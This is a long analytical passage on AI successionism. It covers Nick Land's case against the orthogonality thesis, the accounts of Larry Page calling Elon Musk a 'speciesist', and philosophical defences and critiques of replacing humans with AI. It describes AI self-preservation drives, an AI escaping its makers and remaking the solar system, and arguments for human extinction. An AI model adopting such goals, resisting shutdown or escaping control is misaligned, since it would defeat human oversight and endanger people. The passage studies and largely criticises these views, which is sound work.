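Land's essay "Teleoplexy" appeared in 2014 in *#Accelerate*, an anthology of accelerationist writing. The title is his word for a process whose purpose is its own intensification. He meant the loop between commerce and technology that he had described years before, in which more machinery, once a means of making goods, becomes the goal. He had made a similar point in "Monkey Business", a 2013 blog post. Michael Anissimov, another neoreactionary, had written that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replied that modernity consists of reversing means and ends in this way, and that the only alternative was to stay stupid.

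Land's blog, Xenosystems, is now defunct, but Passage Publishing has collected posts from it in a book. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the book at length on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write (jessicata 2024, *Book review*).

Interest in Land grew sharply in 2025. *Compact* and the *Financial Times* ran long articles about him, and *Spike Art Magazine* remarked that he was suddenly everywhere. In October, Tucker Carlson and a guest spent nearly half an hour discussing his ideas about AI on a show that millions of people watched. Sobchak writes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint".

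Early in 2026 the founder of Numerai, a hedge fund that trades using AI, flew Land to San Francisco, where about a hundred people heard him speak at a mansion. Later that night a smaller group questioned him around a fire pit, and many of them mentioned jobs at AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The musician Grimes asked whether anyone could turn AI toward human ends, or whether it would simply eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful.

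### The orthogonality thesis

Many AI safety researchers worry that a machine could be extremely clever and still want something worthless. The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which takes the Earth apart for materials. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the general idea as the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means.

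*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares this with David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but takes "intelligence" more narrowly, as something like efficiency at reaching goals. Bostrom's thesis is also only about what is possible. He adds in a note that people might find it very hard to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. The thesis also doesn't imply that paperclip makers are likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the possibility and then arguing as though they had shown the danger to be probable.

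The second thesis in Bostrom's paper is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that nearly any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more efficient. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would try to avoid being switched off, because it could not make them once it was off.

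### Land's case against it

Land accepted these shared drives but denied that there were any other real goals. In his post "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he wrote that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he argued that evolution had only ever produced final goals from instrumental ones that outgrew their original purpose. Parental love, for instance, presumably exists because it helped genes to spread, but parents now want their children to be happy whether or not this spreads their genes.

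Intelligence is the most useful means, because it helps with every other goal. Land adds that a mind cannot become intelligent unless it wants to think. In "Stupid Monsters" he argues that a superintelligence would have to keep working on itself, including its motives, and that the idea of it obeying a fixed outside order forever is laughable. Human brains evolved under a similar order, to reproduce, and came to pursue other things. People did not reliably obey the commandments of Moses either. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maker is incoherent, because a mind that kept such a goal would not be intelligent enough to take over.

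Land also thinks that a mind which puts all its effort into improving itself will outcompete one that diverts effort to some other purpose. In "Hell-Baked" he argues more broadly that only merciless selection has ever produced anything of value. One reply on LessWrong was that selection can be limited. It gave the example of a healthy immune system, which stops germs from competing for the body, and suggested that a world government could in principle stop rival AIs from competing too.

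### Whether a means becomes an end

Pollack illustrates instrumental goals with a man who has to get a car in order to drive to Akron. The example counts against Land's view, because the car matters to the man as a way to reach Akron, and he would never get there if he kept improving the car instead of driving it.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has 100 tonnes of steel and can make one crate of paperclips from each tonne. Each tonne it uses up in research lets it make one more crate from every tonne that remains. If it uses x tonnes for research, it makes (1 + x)(100 − x) crates. The total is highest when x is about 50, which gives roughly 2,550 crates, compared with 100 if it does no research. An AI whose goal was intelligence itself would use all 100 tonnes for research and make no paperclips.

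The two machines would behave alike for the first half of the project. Some of Land's readers on LessWrong noticed that the same holds on a much larger scale, since a sensible paperclip maker would secure as much of the universe as it could before making any paperclips. So even if all the superintelligences we could observe were improving themselves, we could not infer their final goals from that.

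Evolution has turned many means into ends, including sweet food, sex, friendship and revenge, and humans have kept them all while becoming the most intelligent animals on Earth. Nothing in that history suggests that intelligence will be the only goal to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, cites evolution's failure to pass on its own "goal" as a reason to expect alignment to be difficult. This conclusion is safer than Land's because, if selection for one thing produces minds that want another, those minds could want almost anything.

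Pollack is willing to suppose that all our values are by-products of evolution, but he draws a different conclusion. If there are no purposes in nature, he is free to choose his own, and he would choose human ones ("I'm with the monkeys").

### Whether a mind would change its own goal

An AI deciding whether to rewrite its final goal has to judge the change by its present goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Similarly, in a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die.

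Land thought this example was too easy, because Gandhi knows beforehand what the pill will do. In "Will-to-Think" he offers Gandhi a different pill, which will greatly increase his intelligence but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee, since only someone who has taken it could follow the reasoning behind the change. Land argues that refusing it means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He believes that only people who take the pill have a consistent position, because nobody can defend refusing it without relying on thought.

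This is his best argument, because much real learning is like the second pill. A student who takes up philosophy cannot know what she will care about by the end. But Gandhi has more than two choices, as one reader on LessWrong objected. He could look for a safer way to become cleverer, or first try to work out what keeping his values would involve. He might also take the pill because he expects a cleverer Gandhi to prevent more killing, and then he would be taking it for the sake of non-violence.

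The point about consistency fails because using thought to reach a decision does not make thought the purpose of the decision. Someone who stops to work out how to rescue a drowning child does so for the child's sake. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains of a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". That seems fair here, since Land counts an argued objection as a concession to him and an unargued one as a refusal to think.

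### Taylor's middle position

Taylor would take Land's pill, but does not think Land's argument rules out a paperclip maker. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor states Land's view precisely, which Land never did, and calls it the Diagonality Thesis: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." The standard theory of rational choice does not support this thesis. It requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent, so that the agent does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore want different things for ever.

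Taylor also rejects a strong form of orthogonality that Yudkowsky has described, the claim that a strange goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to build, apart from the difficulty of computing how to pursue the goal. Taylor's most persuasive reason is that any goal is about things the agent believes exist, and a more intelligent agent will revise those beliefs. Paperclips are a natural category for creatures about as intelligent as we are, but they may not be for a mind that thinks in terms of physics we have not discovered. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry an old goal over into a new picture of the world.

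Another reason is mathematical. An agent chooses by multiplying how likely it thinks each outcome is by how much it values that outcome. If it comes to think rain twice as likely, relative to dry weather, and to care half as much about what happens when it rains, the two changes cancel out and it acts as before. Behaviour alone therefore cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values, which makes Taylor doubt that learning could change all the beliefs and leave the values untouched. Taylor considers this a weaker argument, and it is, because an engineer who could inspect the program might still find the two stored separately.

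If Taylor is right, intelligence and goals affect each other, but minds need not all converge on the same goals. That would undermine hopes of setting an AI's goal permanently. It would also give Land little support, since an AI's goal could change into a worthless one.

### The argument from selection

A more recent defender of Land on LessWrong drops the claim that a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible, and argues that it would lose to a rival that only wants more power and understanding. An AI with a narrow goal has to keep translating the goal into each new picture of the world, which uses up computation. The rival has less to translate, and the defender expects this advantage to decide a long enough race. This argument improves on Land's because it does not depend on what a mind must want to count as intelligent.

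The argument depends on AIs continuing to compete. The first AI to get far enough ahead might disable all its rivals, and after that a little inefficiency would hardly matter. The defender admits that this is the main point in dispute, and replies that even an AI without rivals would have to think hard about repairs, unforeseen threats and the loyalty of its own descendants. It would, but it could do all that thinking and still have making paperclips as its final goal.

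### What would follow if Land were right

The orthogonality thesis is a large part of why anyone who welcomes AI successors has to consider that the ones we get might be worthless. If Land were right, that outcome would be unlikely, because any superintelligence would end up pursuing intelligence whatever its builders had intended. Nobody would need to solve alignment first, and trying to might even do harm by tying a growing mind to the purposes of a lesser one. In "Pythia Unbound", Land cheers on an imaginary question-answering AI that escapes its makers and rebuilds the solar system as computing machinery.

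But a mind devoted to increasing its own intelligence is not obviously better than one devoted to making paperclips. It might fill the galaxy with computers that only design better computers. Land's defenders answer that making paperclips leads to nothing new, whereas growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. That may be true, but growing intelligence could still fail to generate any, and an AI could become steadily more capable without feeling anything. To call the result good, Land would have to show that intelligence is worth having even if nobody enjoys it or uses it for anything else.

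One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum agrees with Land that minds tend to be drawn toward seeking power for its own sake. The writer calls the result Pythia, a name Land took from the oracle at Delphi. The writer thinks it would be a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth, but that humans might still avoid it by building an AI that checks itself for changes in its values and restores an earlier copy when it finds them.

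## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

By several accounts, Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a party in California because Musk preferred humans to digital minds. This is the most famous successionist remark of the 2010s, but it is known only from other people's recollections, whereas Land published his views. Page was running Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. If he meant what some of these accounts suggest, a successionist was in charge of one of the world's strongest AI programmes. The story is now a common introduction to the subject. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, opened an essay with it, which SSC Podcast (2024) released as audio.

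### The accounts

Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT, gives the earliest printed account in *Life 3.0*. He was a guest at a party that Musk and his wife at the time, Talulah Riley, threw in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, he and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page regarded as a red herring. Later, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

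Tegmark calls the position Page defended "digital utopianism". It holds that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

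Much of Page's position is familiar from the 1990s. Tegmark traces it to Moravec's *Mind Children* and names the AI researcher Richard Sutton as another defender. The charge of speciesism is newer, since Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior machines in bondage, while Page, according to Tegmark, treated a preference for humans as a moral fault.

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which *TIME* excerpted as *The control key* (2023), places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk argues that AI systems without safeguards might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thinks this is sentimental, because consciousness in a machine would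 be just as valuable, and he calls Musk a "specist". Musk answers that he is pro-human.

Three months later, *The New York Times* published *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which drew on conversations with two people who attended Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. It describes Page and Musk talking by a fire pit after dinner while some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. In this account, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win.

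Musk has told the story many times. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson about late-night talks at Page's house in Palo Alto, according to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'*. He repeated it to CNBC (2023) in May, and later that year in an interview that Fridman published in full as *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

On 28 April 2026, Musk described the exchange with Page under oath in a federal court in Oakland, where he was suing OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated it to a meeting in 2015. According to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News, 2026), Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".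 Musk said he told Page that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist.

| Account | Date and place of the exchange | Who vouches for it | The charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015, party in Napa Valley | Tegmark, who was there | "specieist", "at times" |
| Musk to Carlson, April 2023 (The Christian Post) | No date, Page's house in Palo Alto | Musk, who mentions other witnesses | "speciesist", after Musk asked about keeping humanity safe |
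| Musk to CNBC, May 2023 | No date, talks at Page's house | Musk | "specist", "the final straw" |
| Isaacson, September 2023 (*The control key*) | 2013, birthday party in Napa Valley | Apparently Musk | "specist", during one argument |
| Musk to Fridman, 2023 | No date, after Google bought DeepMind | Musk | "speciesist", "at one point" |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | July 2015, party in Napa Valley | Two unnamed guests | "specieist", at the end of the argument |
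| Musk in court, April 2026 (Aaj News, Roytburg) | 2015 | Musk, under oath | "speciesist", after Musk called Page's view insane |

### When it happened, and how often

The evidence for 2015 is much stronger than the evidence for 2013. Tegmark, who was present, gives the day, the *Times* reporters give the same month, and Musk gave the same year in court. If the quarrel had happened in 2013, it would have come before Google bought DeepMind, and Musk's attempt to prevent that purchase would look like a response to what Page had said.

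Musk's lawsuit contains both versions of when the exchange happened. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* summarises his 2024 complaint, which places the exchange before Musk's failed attempt to talk Page out of the acquisition. Two years later, Musk told the court it happened in 2015. The complaint also gives Musk's "pro-human" retort in nearly the words that Isaacson printed, so the lawyers may have taken the scene from the biography.

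Isaacson or his source probably attached the wrong year to the famous argument, although there may have been two quarrels. Musk describes conversations on many nights, and Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes an earlier biographer, Ashlee Vance, on Musk's fear that Page might be working on "the end of mankind". The disagreement was a long one, so Page could have made the charge of speciesism more than once. It is harder to believe that he made it to the same effect at two of Musk's birthday parties in the same valley. Another retelling, Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* essay, moves the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out.

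### How good the witnesses are

Musk told Carlson that there had been witnesses but, as Futurism pointed out, did not name any. Tegmark is the only witness who has given an account under his own name, and he is not neutral. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Musk also called Tegmark a friend on CNBC, and Penguin Random House's page for Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* quotes Musk praising it.

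However, Tegmark published his account six years before Musk began telling the story on television, and long before there was a lawsuit. It also does not read like an attempt to damage Page. Tegmark plainly likes Page, whom he describes as thoughtful and soft-spoken, and he explains Page's reasons more fully than Musk ever has.

The two guests who spoke to the *Times* provide less corroboration than they seem to, because the article does not name them and one could be Tegmark. The article uses his spelling, "specieist", and his phrase "digital utopia", so the reporters had probably at least read his book. Even so, Page very likely used the word, and did so in July 2015.

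Page's beliefs are less certain. Musk told Fridman that Page had "even yelled" at him, whereas Metz and colleagues describe Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, making his case in a whisper. Musk might have meant "yelled" loosely. But no one else supports the most shocking part of his testimony, that Page would accept the death of every human so long as AI survived. Neither Tegmark nor the *Times* reporters mention it, and Musk did not include it in his 2023 interviews with CNBC and Fridman.

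Some of the evidence suggests that Page's view was milder. In the *Times* account, he expects humans to merge with machines, which is closer to the hopes of de Garis's Cyborgs than to successionism. Musk described Page's position similarly in July 2024. According to Benzinga, he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that Page thought we would all upload our minds to computers, but added "if I'm not misspeaking". Tegmark, too, groups views on AI partly by whether people expect it to be good for humanity, and he puts the digital utopians among those who do.

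The evidence that Page welcomed digital minds as the next stage of evolution is decent, since Tegmark and Isaacson agree on this, though Isaacson probably heard it from Musk. That would make Page a successionist if he also thought it acceptable for those minds to replace humans. The claim that Page was content for humans to die out rests only on Musk's word.

None of these accounts includes a comment from Page on the quarrel. His remarks on the record are milder. In 2006 he told a London audience that the ultimate search engine would understand everything in the world. In 2014 he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which he called a worthy goal. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer version of the *Times* article, reports that he argued at a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board four weeks after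 the party that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. An ordinary technology executive could say any of these things as easily as a successionist could. His silence about the quarrel is also weak evidence, because he may see nothing to gain from arguing with Musk.

### Musk's interest in the story

Musk tells the story to explain why OpenAI exists. He told CNBC that Google had three-quarters of the world's AI talent and that the man in charge did not care about safety, so he set up the opposite of Google, a non-profit that would publish its work. In his lawsuit he accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying that mission by turning OpenAI into a business. Page's insult is useful evidence for Musk's case because it suggests that Musk acted out of concern for humanity and that everyone knew what OpenAI was for.

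OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had cared about beating Google, not about keeping OpenAI a non-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports Savitt's claim that Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit version. Musk also had to acknowledge on the stand that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. None of this shows that Musk invented the quarrel with Page, since he could have feared Google's plans and also wanted to own the alternative.

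It is unclear how much the insult contributed to the end of the friendship. Musk has called it the final straw, but he told Fridman, and said much the same in court, that the friendship broke over OpenAI, and above all over his recruiting the scientist Ilya Sutskever from Google. Losing such an employee to a friend would annoy most executives, whatever they thought about digital minds.

The trial did not test whether the story was true. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did not rule on the merits. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk promised to appeal.

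Musk's own position has moved closer to the one he attributes to Page. In *Elon Musk*, a 2026 podcast with Patel, he still called himself "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". But he did not think people could control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and he expected robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy. He hoped to give AI values that would spread intelligence and consciousness, and argued that such an AI would keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks. He is forecasting control succession and trying to make the best of it. Zvi concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk will now be satisfied as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That seems a little harsh, given how often Musk returned to human survival.

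### What speciesism means

The accusation of speciesism deserves an answer whether or not Page made it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears it from AI researchers at dinners and parties. Slashdot quotes him describing their view that people carry "a reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour people over AI. He thinks few researchers believe this, but that those few are very influential.

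The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet against experiments on animals. He argued that biologists since Darwin had found no sharp break between humans and other animals, and asked why there should still be a sharp moral distinction between them. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He defined speciesism as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He argued that it is wrong for the same reason as racism, because both give less weight to pain based on the group the sufferer belongs to.

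Singer's alternative is to give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. This can still mean treating individuals differently. A slap that would hurt a baby might hardly bother a horse, so there is more reason not to slap the baby. But some harder blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and Singer thinks inflicting it without good reason would be just as wrong. Only beings that can feel have interests, so being kicked down the road would harm a mouse but not a stone.

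The objection to speciesism extends easily to machines, even though they are not a biological species. Suppose an AI can feel pain, and an engineer is about to run a test that will hurt it as much as an hour of bad toothache would hurt a person. If she would never do this to a person but goes ahead because the AI is only a computer, she is discounting its pain because of what it is made of. In Isaacson's account, Page makes a similar point when he asks why consciousness in a machine would be worth less than ours. If the machine is conscious, it is hard to see why its consciousness would be worth less.

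Suppose a sentient AI wants to kill the thousand people who live in a valley so that it can build a data centre there. The principle of giving equal weight to equal interests requires us to count the AI's interest in thinking faster, but also each person's much greater interest in staying alive. If the AI ignored the villagers' interests because they were only human, it would itself be speciesist. The principle therefore also protects humans from the AI.

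Musk conceded more than he needed to when he accepted the label "speciesist". He could object to human extinction because human lives count, without claiming that they count for more than the lives of equally sentient machines. Similarly, someone can object to killing every dog on Earth without thinking that dogs matter more than other animals.

A defender of Page could reply that a million AIs might die unless the villagers give up their valley. Singer also thinks that death is a greater loss for a being with plans for its future than for one that lives from moment to moment, so a mind with far larger plans than ours might have more to lose than we do. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that there is no room for both humans and AIs and that the AIs have more at stake, and the charge of speciesism establishes neither. It also concerns AIs that already exist. A company that decides not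 to build a million AIs has not killed any or frustrated anyone's wish to live. To count their absence as a loss, one must believe that we ought to bring happy beings into existence, and many people who care a great deal about animals reject that.

Tegmark reports that Page called machine consciousness a red herring. If Page meant that consciousness does not matter, he had no basis for calling Musk a speciesist, because a machine that feels nothing has no interests to neglect. He may have meant only that the question distracts from what machines will be able to do. In Isaacson's version, Page's argument depends on machines being conscious.

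### Bernard Williams and the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, that people could admit to favouring humans and defend it. People once believed that humans had a special importance in the universe because God had made them in his image or put them at the centre of it. Many who gave up that belief concluded that humans are not important and that favouring them must be a prejudice. Williams replied that this conclusion still assumes a cosmic point of view from which humans are insignificant. If there is no such point of view, humans are neither significant nor insignificant to the universe.

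Humans matter to one another, and on Williams's account this needs no cosmic justification. The fact that someone is human can itself be a reason to help them. It does not have to stand for some other quality, such as intelligence, that an animal or a machine might have more of. This does not imply that other creatures don't matter. People can care very much about animals, but they do so with human sympathies.

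Williams tested this with a story about aliens who come to Earth and are wiser and more benevolent than we are. After studying us, they conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Someone who thinks all partiality towards humans is prejudice would have to help the aliens if their reasoning was sound. Williams thought people could resist without first refuting the aliens, and that the question would be which side one was on. Musk told Fridman that he had asked Page nearly the same question: "what team are you on, Larry?"

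This is a good answer to the next-stage argument. When Page calls digital life the next step in cosmic evolution, he speaks as if the cosmos had a project that we might delay. If Williams is right, there is no such project, and people who decline to make way for machines are obstructing only other people's plans.

The obvious objection is that a racist could use the same defence. He could say that white people matter more to him, though not to the universe, and ask other white people which side they are on. Singer raised this objection in a later edition of *Practical Ethics*, pointing out that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason.

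Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism. He argued that racists seldom rely on race alone, and usually claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous. Those claims are false, and without them the racist has little reason left to offer, whereas "he's a human being" does not depend on any such falsehood. This describes many racists accurately, but it does not address one who makes no false claims and simply prefers his own kind, and most of us would think no better of him.

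A better reply is that racism divides people who could share a life, argue with one another and live under the same laws. This distinguishes race from species fairly well for cattle. It works less well for AI, because a sentient machine that could talk with us might be able to do all of this with us, and would then be more like an excluded race than like cattle.

Williams's defence still supports a limited partiality towards humans. We accept that a father may save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, but not that he may burn down the stranger's house to give her some small benefit. Humans could likewise refuse to give up their future to better minds without claiming a right to torment or own them. But the candid racist can still use the same reasoning to justify saving white strangers first, and Williams does not fully explain why that is objectionable when saving humans first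 is not.

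## Philosophers and economists who defend replacement

Several academics have published a case for digital minds, which Page never did. The philosopher Eric Dietrich wrote in *After The Humans Are Gone* that nothing better could happen to humans, or to the rest of life on Earth, than for us to build intelligent machines and then cause our own extinction. Derek Shiller reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. His paper is the most careful of these defences and makes each step of its argument explicit.

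### Shiller's argument

Shiller's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. We will be able to leave out many human faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these beings could have much better lives than ours.
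3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if we spent them on artificial beings.
4. When a comparatively small sacrifice by us would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if different beings come into existence as a result.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be low.

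He concludes that once we can build such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Shiller mostly takes the first two premises for granted. He expects designed minds to be happier because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, and a designer need not copy its results. The argument is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to beings deliberately designed to live well, and does not support whatever AIs companies happen to build.

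Shiller works hardest on the fourth premise, which faces the non-identity problem made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a government decides to burn more coal. Over a century, the decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have been born without it. If their lives are still worth living, the decision did not make any of them worse off. Yet most of us think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that the wrong lies in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one, rather than in making particular people worse off. If so, we have just as much reason to choose a higher level over a lower one. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if benefits could not make up for harms.

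This is a good argument against anyone who objects only to harming particular people, but it doesn't quite justify replacement. In the coal case, people will exist either way, and we are deciding what conditions they live in. Someone can believe that we owe a decent start to whoever comes next without believing that we should look for the happiest possible occupants of the planet. Shiller supports the stronger belief with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one with the best expected life, but many people reject that principle too.

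### A worked example

The case for replacement depends heavily on whose welfare counts, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a planet can support either 10 billion humans per generation, each with a lifetime welfare of 50 points, or 40 billion artificial beings with 80 points each. The table shows welfare, in billions of points, for the present generation and the next three. In the gradual option, people have no children, which lowers each person's welfare by 5 points. In the violent option, machines kill everyone halfway through life and replace them half a generation sooner.

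| Option | People alive now | Everyone who comes later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans carry on | 10 × 50 = 500 | 3 × 10 × 50 = 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Gradual replacement | 10 × 45 = 450 | 3 × 40 × 80 = 9,600 | 10,050 |
| Violent replacement | 10 × 25 = 250 | 3.5 × 40 × 80 = 11,200 | 11,450 |

According to the total view in population ethics, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. On that view, gradual replacement is much better than humanity continuing. Shiller's argument does not depend on the total view, because the artificial beings would also be better off on average than humans.

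Now suppose we count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. This excludes the artificial beings, who exist only if we make them, and our unborn descendants. Carrying on as humans then scores 500 points, against 450 and 250 for the other two options, so humans should carry on.

The violent option ranks highest on the total view, which is awkward for Shiller because he defends replacement by consent. He says that his thesis does not justify imposing replacement on people who do not want it, and that nobody has to commit suicide. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle anyone to go on having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do. But his fourth premise requires only that the living lose comparatively little, and in the table, under the violent option, the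 living lose 250 points and later beings gain 9,700. Shiller's objection to force rests on a belief in rights that is not part of his argument.

The view that only existing people count gives strong grounds for opposing forced replacement, but weak grounds for opposing gradual replacement. If artificial companions made childless people happier than parents, with 55 points of happiness rather than 45, the view would imply that humanity should die out. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, accepts roughly this consequence. Torres leans towards "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in getting there. On these views, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. By contrast, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have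 children would be the greatest crime conceivable, because of the happiness it would prevent. But his reason does not count against human extinction if happy machines replace us.

In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks proposes a view between utilitarianism and egoism. He multiplies each being's welfare by its "connectedness" to the agent who is judging, a number from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and character the other being carries. Features that many beings share count for little, because those beings divide the credit for them. The formula becomes utilitarianism if connectedness is 1 for everybody, and egoism if it is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else.

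A simplified version of this idea gives all humans full weight and all machines some lower weight *c*, which changes the second row of the table to 450 + 9,600*c*. Carrying on is better whenever *c* is below about 0.16, so a person could care a tenth as much about each artificial being as about each human and still prefer humanity to continue. But the formula doesn't establish whether that weighting is right. Successors that knew us well and remembered us might earn a higher weight, and with enough of them the sum would favour replacement again.

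### Whether anything about humans is irreplaceable

Shiller considers three reasons for keeping humans. The first is that struggle and weakness give our lives depth. He replies that we could design artificial beings with whatever weaknesses are good for them, and that evolution is very unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of cancer, for example. The second is that medicine could perfect humans. He expects this to be harder than creating artificial beings, and adds that human bodies would still need a lot of land and food. The third is that humans make the world more diverse. He answers that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that anyone who still wanted humans for variety could keep a few small communities of them.

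Those small communities are a larger concession than he suggests. If keeping a few million people requires almost no sacrifice, the argument gives little reason to eliminate a small human population, so "extinction" overstates what it supports.

Nina Panickssery makes a simpler objection in *Why I am not a successionist*. She prefers her own kind, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Shiller expects this reaction and classes it with biases about sex and race. The family comparison is a fair objection to anyone who treats people as interchangeable containers of welfare. But like Bernard Williams's defence of humanity, it leaves open which kinds of partiality are acceptable.

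Shiller treats artificial successors as the goal, but Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, treat them as a fallback. They hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing beyond Earth has value, then life here, and human life above all, has enormous importance in the universe. But if a virus or climate collapse were about to wipe us out, they think we should try to pass some of that value on to humanoid robots that imitate our best qualities.

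Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the money might do more good if we spent it on preventing human extinction. He also saw a problem with using the robots as insurance against a hostile superintelligence, because a network of friendly AIs strong enough to protect our successors from it should be able to protect us too.

His other objection is that Lavazza and Vilaça require successors only to be conscious or rational, which would let in machines that feel nothing. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks few would, and a world of brilliant but unconscious machines seems to have little value for the same reason. This leaves the proposal defensible only for conscious successors, which nobody yet knows how to identify with confidence.

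Torres cited the paper as an example of "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026) answered in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* that he and Lavazza had advocated neither extinction nor replacement, and had only asked what to do if extinction became unavoidable. He is right about their proposal, but they came much closer to successionism in one sentence, where they suggested that a superintelligence that destroyed everyone might count as humanity's "super-successor", since it would contain much of what humans had been and done.

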